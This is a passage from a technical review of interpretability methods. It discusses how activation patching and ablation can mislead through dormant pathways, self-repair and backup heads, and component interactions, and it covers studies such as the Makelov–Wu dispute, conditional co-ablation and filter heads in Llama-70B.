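| Class A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
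| Average of the class A inputs | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The intervention works on both class B inputs, but on the first it works only through $u_3$, which is off for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this mechanism.

In the last row, which follows from the same weights, the input is the average of the two class A inputs. It contains nothing from class B, yet the network doesn't classify it as class A. Mean ablation with a class average could therefore make the network fail even though the average preserves the information about the class.

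An abnormal state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third possible answer and a separate context signal. After the shift, the network still answers A when the signal is weak, but a somewhat stronger signal makes it give the third answer, which the same signal wouldn't do in a normal run. Testing the intervention in only one context could easily miss this effect.

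To reduce divergence, they added a term to DAS's training objective that pulls each altered vector towards an average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the term alone reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes outside the training set.

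However, the term reduces all divergence without identifying which divergence is misleading. An average of natural vectors also isn't always a safe target, as the last row of the table shows. The term works by changing what DAS learns, so it can't help with zero or mean ablation, which involve no learning.

### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way that an intervention can succeed through an unused route. Their example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and outputs $x$ again:

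$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
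2. Their projections onto $\mathbf{v}$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, entirely because of $h_1$.
3. Adding $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $\mathbf{v}$ to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if $\mathbf{v}$ carried the input.

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would leave the output at 1. The patch works because the variation in $h_1$ sets how far to move along $\mathbf{v}$, and that movement switches on $h_2$.

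Directional ablation would be just as misleading. Removing everything along $\mathbf{v}$ turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, so the output is $-x + x = 0$ for every input. The direction would appear both necessary and sufficient.

This can happen in many dimensions of a transformer's MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the layer writes. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in an IOI prompt. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the known circuit. They then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders.

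| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Runs giving the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the layer's output weights ignore. They expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

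In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually include some of that variation. They also point out that the small network can be read as computing $x - x + x$, with $\mathbf{v}$ carrying one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network, but say that in a real transformer the equivalent reading would have to mix activations from different components.

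Wu and colleagues also argue that discarding the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output would make the test reject $h_3$, the direction that carries the signal. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. But they don't rescale this vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The misleading direction $\mathbf{v}$ also passes the rescaled test, because the part of it that affects the output lies along the same line. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

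Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of runs, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not have generalised to others. Wu and colleagues add that a 50% fall in logit difference can be trivial, as when the right answer's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. On IOI, however, the average logit difference started at about 3.5, so a fall of nearly half is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer.

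When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got almost the same result, with 4% success in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. Both groups therefore have evidence that this MLP layer carries little information about name order. They disagree mainly about what a successful patch along the MLP direction would show. For the narrower question of whether the intact model relies on that layer, the lack of any effect from patching the whole layer is better evidence than such a patch.

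### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

It is hard to determine how often interventions work through unused routes, because nobody knows the true mechanism in a real model. To create known cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted unused routes in GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit in a planted route switches on only when its input exceeds the largest value it reaches on any of the benchmark prompts. The routes therefore don't change the model's behaviour on those prompts, but an intervention can push a unit's input over the threshold and switch the unit on.

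The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun. An intervention counted as successful if it made the model give the other answer. The researchers tested whether a success depended on the planted pathway by switching the pathway off and checking whether the answer reverted. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-activation patches, average-difference shifts and several versions of DAS.

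They then scored methods for detecting these wrong-mechanism successes. Some measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones at the point of intervention. Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the model with each later MLP neuron held within the range seen in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much support for the answer disappears.

Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the averages for different models, tasks and types of pathway. Some pathways push individual neurons outside their normal range, while others spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each one within it.

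| Detector | Neurons leave their normal range | Neurons stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projecting onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention is a poor and often misleading warning sign. In every model on the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

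The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because holding neurons within their normal range is nearly the same as switching off a pathway that works by pushing them outside it. The right-hand column is a fairer test, and no detector in that column worked on every model and task.

DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on the pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on abnormal downstream activity reduced that share to under 5%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes on that task came from the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

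Standard interventions looked much safer in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of their successes relied heavily on neurons outside the normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where 49 of 154 successes relied heavily on such neurons after the researchers barred DAS from using its usual direction and the main direction of variation. These figures are weak evidence about pathways whose neurons stay within range, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of those pathways when the researchers had planted them. The study also examined interventions that produce an expected answer, so it did not measure how often an ablation makes a model fail for the wrong reason.

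### When removal overstates or understates a component's role

Removal can mislead even when it causes no abnormal behaviour in later layers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) formalises this for ablations that delete a direction from a component's weights. The theory assumes that components make separate additive contributions, that removing one leaves the others unchanged, and that the model's decision is the sign of a linear score.

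Let component $i$ contribute $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to the score on input $x$, where $\beta_i$ is fixed and $\alpha_i(x)$ depends on the input. Take two inputs, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and run the model on $x_B$. The score then changes by

$$\text{patching from } x_A:\ \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)\big), \qquad \text{removal}:\ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B) .$$

Patching measures how much the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while removal measures its whole contribution to one of them. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If $\alpha_i$ is 5 on both inputs, patching leaves the score unchanged but removal changes it by $5\beta_i$, so removal overstates the component's role in the difference between the inputs. A massive activation that hardly varies between inputs is an extreme case.

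To see the opposite error, suppose three components each contribute −0.5 on $x_B$ and 1 on $x_A$, and the rest of the model adds 0.5 to both. The total score is −1 on $x_B$ and 3.5 on $x_A$. Patching any one component raises the score on $x_B$ to 0.5 and flips the decision, but removing any one raises it only to −0.5. Each component therefore looks dispensable when removed alone, although removing all three would flip the decision.

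Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up a value by its key. A marker indicates whether the key is plain or coded, and the model must decode a coded key before looking it up. In one network, patching a single MLP layer's output flipped 85% of answers, but ablating the corresponding weights still left the model correct on 57% of inputs.

The assumption that other components stay unchanged often fails, because removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derived a formula for the resulting error and measured the discrepancy in 39 ablations across five networks. The theory predicted the ablated model's answers less often when the discrepancy was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais withdrew a threshold that had seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones cleanly in the first 14 ablations, because it failed in nine of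 all 39.

In one of these networks, the choice of ablation reversed the model's error. Removing a single attention head made the model treat plain keys as coded on 93% of the relevant inputs. Removing the same head together with its layer's MLP made the model treat coded keys as plain on 97.7%.

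## Necessity when other components can compensate

Suppose that either of two components, A and B, can supply the information a later layer needs, and that the logit difference is 10 as long as at least one does. Removing either one alone leaves the logit difference at 10, but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating components one at a time would therefore show no effect for A or B, even though the entire logit difference depends on at least one of them being present.

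This is an OR arrangement, like the imaginary model with two identical circuits. In an AND arrangement, the later layer needs both inputs, so removing either one reduces the logit difference to 0. In an additive arrangement, A and B each contribute 5 to the logit difference.

| Arrangement | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Loss from removing both | Joint loss minus the sum of the single losses |
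|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| AND | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Additive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

"Needed" means something different in each row. In the AND case, both components are necessary, while in the OR case, A becomes necessary only once B is removed. In the additive case, whether a component is necessary depends on how large a logit difference counts as success.

Philosophers call a result with two sufficient causes overdetermined. If two marksmen fire at once and either shot would kill, the victim would still have died if either one had not fired, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither did anything. A single ablation tests whether the output would have occurred without a component, which is a poor test of that component's responsibility in such cases.

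In the marksmen's case, both causes are active, but a backup component may do very little until another component fails. The difference matters for local alignment because an active duplicate can have a high alignment score and no ablation effect, while a dormant backup can be near zero on both measures.

### Self-repair

Self-repair happens when later components change their output after an ablation and make good part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda define it for a single attention head as

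$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} ,$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The measure gives the net effect of later components' responses, because these components can also do worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If ablating a head changes the output by exactly the head's direct effect, later components may not have responded, or their repair and breakage may have cancelled out.

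An earlier study by McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in whole layers and named it the Hydra effect. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected the total loss to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's top token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

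Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

"Interpretability in the Wild" reported the backup heads in the IOI circuit and suggested that dropout might have caused them. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, which would reward redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2.

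Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They ablated heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of web text, books and code, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. But it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. Ablating the same head could lower the correct logit by the head's full direct effect on one token, leave it unchanged on another, and raise it on a third. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit after ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation score by assuming that self-repair restores a fixed share of every head's effect, such as 70%.

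### How the repair happens

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, which lowers the normalisation factor $\sigma$. If $\sigma'$ is the smaller factor after the ablation and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

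For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so with a 2% change in scale, the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream gets shorter because a head's output tends to point in the same direction as what other components have written, while an unrelated replacement does not. If so, this kind of repair is especially likely for components that are well aligned with the rest of the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, $\sigma$ fell in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with resampled activations, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

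They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw percentages were often extreme, and they describe the estimate as only a rough indication. The estimate also applies to single logits, and on a logit difference of 3.56, the same 2% change in scale would restore only 0.07.

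Self-repair can also come from reduced erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by cancelling 0.7 of that. Ablating the head also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the single most compensating neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly in both directions, so the top few do not fully explain the compensation.

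It is unclear why models can compensate for missing heads, since nothing removes their heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer refines the previous layers' estimate of the answer. If an early head failed to do a task, the signal that the task needs doing would remain in the residual stream, and a later head with the same ability would respond to it. As evidence for this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names on general text, and they start doing so on IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, the researchers have the impression that other components don't compensate for the loss of induction heads and previous-token heads.

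They also think self-repair harms the search for circuits less than it first appears to. A few components matter far more than the rest, so the search will rarely miss an important one because self-repair hides a fraction of its effect. But this depends on the repair being partial, and for the name movers in GPT-2 small it is nearly complete.

### Scoring components after a removal

When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for the components that compensate by measuring which components' ablation effects grow once a chosen primary set is removed.

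Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after removing a set of components $M$, and $z_0$ the logits of the intact model. For a primary set $S$ and a candidate $u$, define

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}} .$$

The first is the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model, and the second is the effect of removing it from a model that has already lost $S$. The score is the difference in size,

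$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u) .$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change it, and computing it doesn't require the correct answer.

A dormant backup gets a positive score because removing it affects the output only after $S$ is gone. A component scores zero if removing it has the same effect whether or not $S$ is present. In an AND arrangement, removing B has an effect only while A is present, so B's score is negative.

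The method needs the extra state because a score from the intact model can fail completely. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. Let $b$ be a backup and $n$ an irrelevant component, both with an activation of 1, and let the logits be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w .$$

1. In the intact model, $q$ is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula.
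2. Any score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate $b$ and $n$ equally.
3. After the primary set's removal, $q$ is 0 and the bracket equals $a_b$. The backup now supplies the whole of $w$, so removing it loses $w$, while removing $n$ still changes nothing.

The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with one another or examine what they attend to, which turns out to matter in practice.

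The change in a candidate's effect also has an exact meaning. With a single primary component $s$,

$$\delta_{u|s} - \delta_u = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s ,$$

where $\delta_{\{u,s\}}$ is the effect of removing both. The right-hand side is the interaction between the two components, the quantity in the last column of the table above. With three primary components, the change is the sum of seven interactions: one between the candidate and each primary, one with each pair, and one with all three. The method measures this sum without having to measure the seven terms, although terms of opposite sign can cancel within it.

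### How well it finds the backup heads

Removing the name movers changed the model's internals much more than its answers. The figures below are total direct contributions to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise the backup heads, whose contribution roughly tripled, rising by 1.11. The other heads' contribution rose slightly more, by 1.17. Part of that 1.17 is probably due to the negative name movers erasing less, since they have less to counteract once the name movers are removed.

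Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). But about half of the original logit difference remained, so the behaviour doesn't depend entirely on these eleven heads, as it would if they formed a simple OR gate.

The researchers tested the score by taking the three name movers as the primary set and using the score to rank the other 141 heads. They measured success as the probability that a random documented backup ranked above a random other head, so 0.5 is chance.

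| Ranking method | State of the model it uses | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removal, without the subtraction | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the answer | Both | 0.971 |

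The improvement from 0.665 to 0.941 is large, but the fourth row shows that a score from the intact model can find these backups almost as well by measuring which heads are active on the same prompts as the name movers. Real backups aren't fully dormant, and they share other traits with the heads they replace. Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups, so the top of the ranking is less accurate than 0.941 might suggest.

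Using the backups as a reference set risks circularity, because the original researchers identified them by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set of five weakly contributing heads, based only on what heads attend to and copy in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

The result depended on removing the name movers in particular. The researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. When they used these trios as the primary set instead, success fell to about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because when they held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and success rose to 0.983.

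They then tested whether the selected heads produce the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backup heads and 0.27 for random heads, though results varied widely across the random sets.

A larger loss in this test doesn't mean a better choice of backups. The best gradient-based score selected no documented backups, yet freezing its top eight selections caused a loss of 1.36. Ranking by change in direct contribution repeatedly selected a negative name mover, and freezing that selection caused a loss of 1.62. Freezing a negative head prevents its negative contribution from weakening, which blocks repair just as freezing a backup does.

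Other results are weaker. Gong and colleagues tested whether adding the selected heads to a partial circuit would make it respond to the removal of the name movers as the full model does. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 without the added heads and 0.24 with them. Selecting heads by the size of their effect after removal reduced the gap to 0.18, although only one of those eight heads was a documented backup.

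The researchers reply that a small gap can come from the wrong heads, so they also removed the name movers along with each selection and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the rival selection and 1.24 for random heads. This supports their choice over the rival, but 0.99 is large when removing the name movers and documented backups leaves a logit difference of only about 1.3.

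The method agrees modestly with measured repair in other mechanisms. The researchers removed four kinds of head in turn, using three prompt formats for each, and froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The average rank correlation between these measurements and their score was 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads but only 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

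They also removed four induction heads from each of eight other models, along with ten further heads chosen by each method. Averaged over model families, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused 6.7 times as much harm as random ones, and those chosen by a gradient score from the intact model caused 6.9 times as much. The extra removal in conditional co-ablation clearly helped find the IOI backups, but it hasn't yet been shown to help find redundant heads in general.

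### Removing activity and restoring it

A researcher can also detect an OR arrangement by restoring activity. If neither A nor B carries the right information, supplying it to A alone raises the logit difference from 0 to 10. In an AND arrangement, restoring A alone leaves the logit difference at 0.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, formalise the comparison for activation patching. Let $a$ be a normal prompt and $a'$ an altered one, and let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on the normal prompt when component $M$ has its activation from the altered prompt. The two tests measure

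$$\text{removing}:\ Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{restoring}:\ Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') .$$

Subtracting the restoring effect from the removing effect gives

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') .$$

This is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. If M and its bypass form an OR gate worth 10, removing M has an effect of 0, restoring it has an effect of 10, and INT is −10. For an AND gate the effects are 10 and 0, and INT is 10. (The signs are the reverse of those in the first table, which subtracts the single effects from the joint one.)

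INT is zero if the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, the bound on its size increases with the curvature of their response and with how far the change of prompt moves the component and its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern when they ranked attention heads by both effects. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15.

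Neither ranking finds the whole IOI circuit. The removing test misses the backup heads because they interact negatively with other heads that do the same job. The restoring test gives the duplicate-token and previous-token heads scores close to zero, because restoring one of them doesn't help unless the heads it works with are also active.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend using both tests to recover OR-like paths that standard searches miss. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), they divided the connections in the IOI circuit into AND, OR and ADDER (presumably additive) gates. AND gates almost always took inputs from heads with different roles. OR gates usually joined roles in nearby layers, while ADDER gates covered the longest distances and relied more on MLP outputs. The backup heads fit the OR pattern, since they are in layers 9 to 11 and the name movers are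 in layers 9 and 10. Nearby layers may therefore be a good place to look for a component's substitutes, although the evidence comes from a single task.

Interactions also make the effect of removing a group of components hard to predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than removing only the circuit's 26 heads did. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining heads evidently make the wrong name more likely.

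### When many heads share a function

In a larger model, far more than two components may be able to do the same job. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-70B picks an item from a list, such as the only fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call filter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the item that fits the request.

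An attention head computes where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Sharma and colleagues took a filter head's query from a prompt about finding a fruit and inserted it into a prompt about finding a vehicle in a different list. The head then attended to the fruit in the new list, but changing one head was often not enough to alter the model's answer. The researchers attribute this to backup mechanisms and to the other filter heads, whose queries still matched vehicles.

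They therefore searched for a set of heads. They gave every head an on/off switch and trained the switches to make the model choose the fruit, with a penalty for each head switched on. The training selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Replacing the queries of all 79 heads made the model prefer the intended item in 86% of cases.

The necessity test prevented the heads at the end of the prompt from attending to anything except the beginning-of-text token. It included only questions that the intact model answered correctly, and used a separately learned set of heads for each task.

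| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose it in a multiple-choice format | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Choose the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Choose the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

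The first four tasks clearly depend on the selected sets of heads, but the experiment doesn't show that every head in a set is needed. Some may be redundant, and a few may account for most of the effect. The last two tasks involve the same kind of judgement about the items, yet the model hardly needs the selected heads for them. It probably has another way to do these tasks, although the search may also have missed some relevant heads.

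The model's dependence on filter heads also changes with whether the question comes before or after the list. In the experiments above, it came after. When the question comes first, the model can check whether each item matches as it reads the list and store the result at that item's position. Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored vectors so that only one item, which matched neither of the requests used in the test, was marked as a match. With the question first, patching the request in the early and middle layers consistently led the model to choose the marked item. With the question last, the mark had little influence. The filter heads still carried some information about the request in question-first prompts, so the two methods seem to operate in parallel. An ablation test using only question-first prompts might well have suggested that the filter heads were unnecessary.

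### What a single ablation supports

If removing one component makes the behaviour fail, and the failure isn't due to an abnormal state, then the model needs that component on those prompts, given its other components, which did not fully compensate. But the size of the loss does not measure the component's share of the behaviour. In the AND arrangement, removing either A or B causes a loss of 10, which is the whole behaviour, so the two losses add up to 20. With partial self-repair, the measured loss can be much smaller than what the component normally contributes.

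If removing one component changes nothing, the model can do without it while everything else remains available. The component may be idle, one of several active duplicates, a dormant backup, or a main contributor whose loss other components make up for. Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities by measuring the component's direct effect, restoring it in an altered run, or removing it together with likely substitutes. They cannot rule out all of them by exhaustive search, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 trios, and far too many larger sets to test.

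Wang, Liu and colleagues suppress a group of highly aligned neurons, which avoids part of this problem because duplicates within the group are suppressed together. If performance falls, it depends on something in the group, though not necessarily on every neuron in it. If performance doesn't fall, neurons outside the group may have compensated. The alignment ranking could easily have missed them, because a dormant backup writes very little in the intact model.

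## Filtering against a reference set

Ranking neurons by their alignment on code can pick out neurons that the model needs for writing anything, because a neuron that contributes to every kind of text also contributes steadily to code.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-4B. They ranked its MLP neurons on the Python problems of MBPP+ and suppressed the top five in each of its 36 layers. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, rose by 264% on code and by 741% on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The neurons that ranked highest on code therefore mattered even more for encyclopedia prose. Suppressing ten or more per layer severely damaged everything the model generated.

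*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. Removing the components that several languages share made the model worse at predicting brain activity, but it also raised perplexity enormously, so general damage to the model could explain part of the decline.

### How the filter works

Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed reference-set filtering to remove such neurons from the selection. The method needs a second dataset from outside the target behaviour. Within each layer, and separately for MLP neurons and attention channels, it works as follows:

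1. Rank all the neurons by their scores on the target data.
2. Rank them again by their scores on the reference data, using the same scoring rule.
3. Put the top $K_{\text{ref}}$ neurons of the reference ranking on an exclusion list $B$.
4. Go down the target ranking $\Pi$, skip every neuron in $B$, and stop after keeping $K_{\text{sel}}$ neurons.

In symbols, the selected set is

$$S = \text{First}_{K_{\text{sel}}}\big[\, j \in \Pi : j \notin B \,\big] .$$

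For example, take a layer of eight neurons, with code as the target and ordinary text as the reference:

| Neuron | Score on code | Score on text | Rank on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8.5 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 0.2 | 8 |

Without a filter, the top three neurons for code are A, B and C. If $K_{\text{ref}}$ and $K_{\text{sel}}$ are both 3, the exclusion list is A, C and F. The filter skips A and C and keeps B, D and E. The group still has three members because the filter replaces every neuron it skips, but the replacements have lower scores on code.

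The selection depends on $K_{\text{ref}}$, the length of the exclusion list. If $K_{\text{ref}}$ is 4, E joins the list and G replaces it in the selection. If $K_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, F is no longer excluded, even though it scores higher on text than on code. This can happen because the filter never compares a neuron's two scores directly.

### Suppression after filtering

In the main tests on Qwen3-4B, Wang, Liu and colleagues used WikiText-2 as the reference and suppressed the top 1% of MLP neurons that passed the filter, about 97 per layer. They ran the experiment once with neurons chosen on MBPP+ and once with those chosen on MATH-500. HumanEval+ and AMC test the same two skills with problems that were not used to choose the neurons. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

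| Benchmark | Subject | Intact model | Code-selected neurons suppressed | Maths-selected neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Python | 82.28 | 3.17 | 70.20 |
| HumanEval+ | Python | 83.54 | 1.22 | 67.49 |
| MATH-500 | Maths | 94.40 | 85.41 | 29.00 |
| AMC | Competition maths | 87.31 | 75.11 | 11.94 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 81.37 | 82.35 | 77.79 |
| GPQA | Expert science | 45.45 | 52.53 | 40.40 |

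With the code-selected neurons suppressed, the model solved almost no coding problems but still solved most maths problems. Its failure on HumanEval+ shows that the neurons matter for more than the particular problems in MBPP+.

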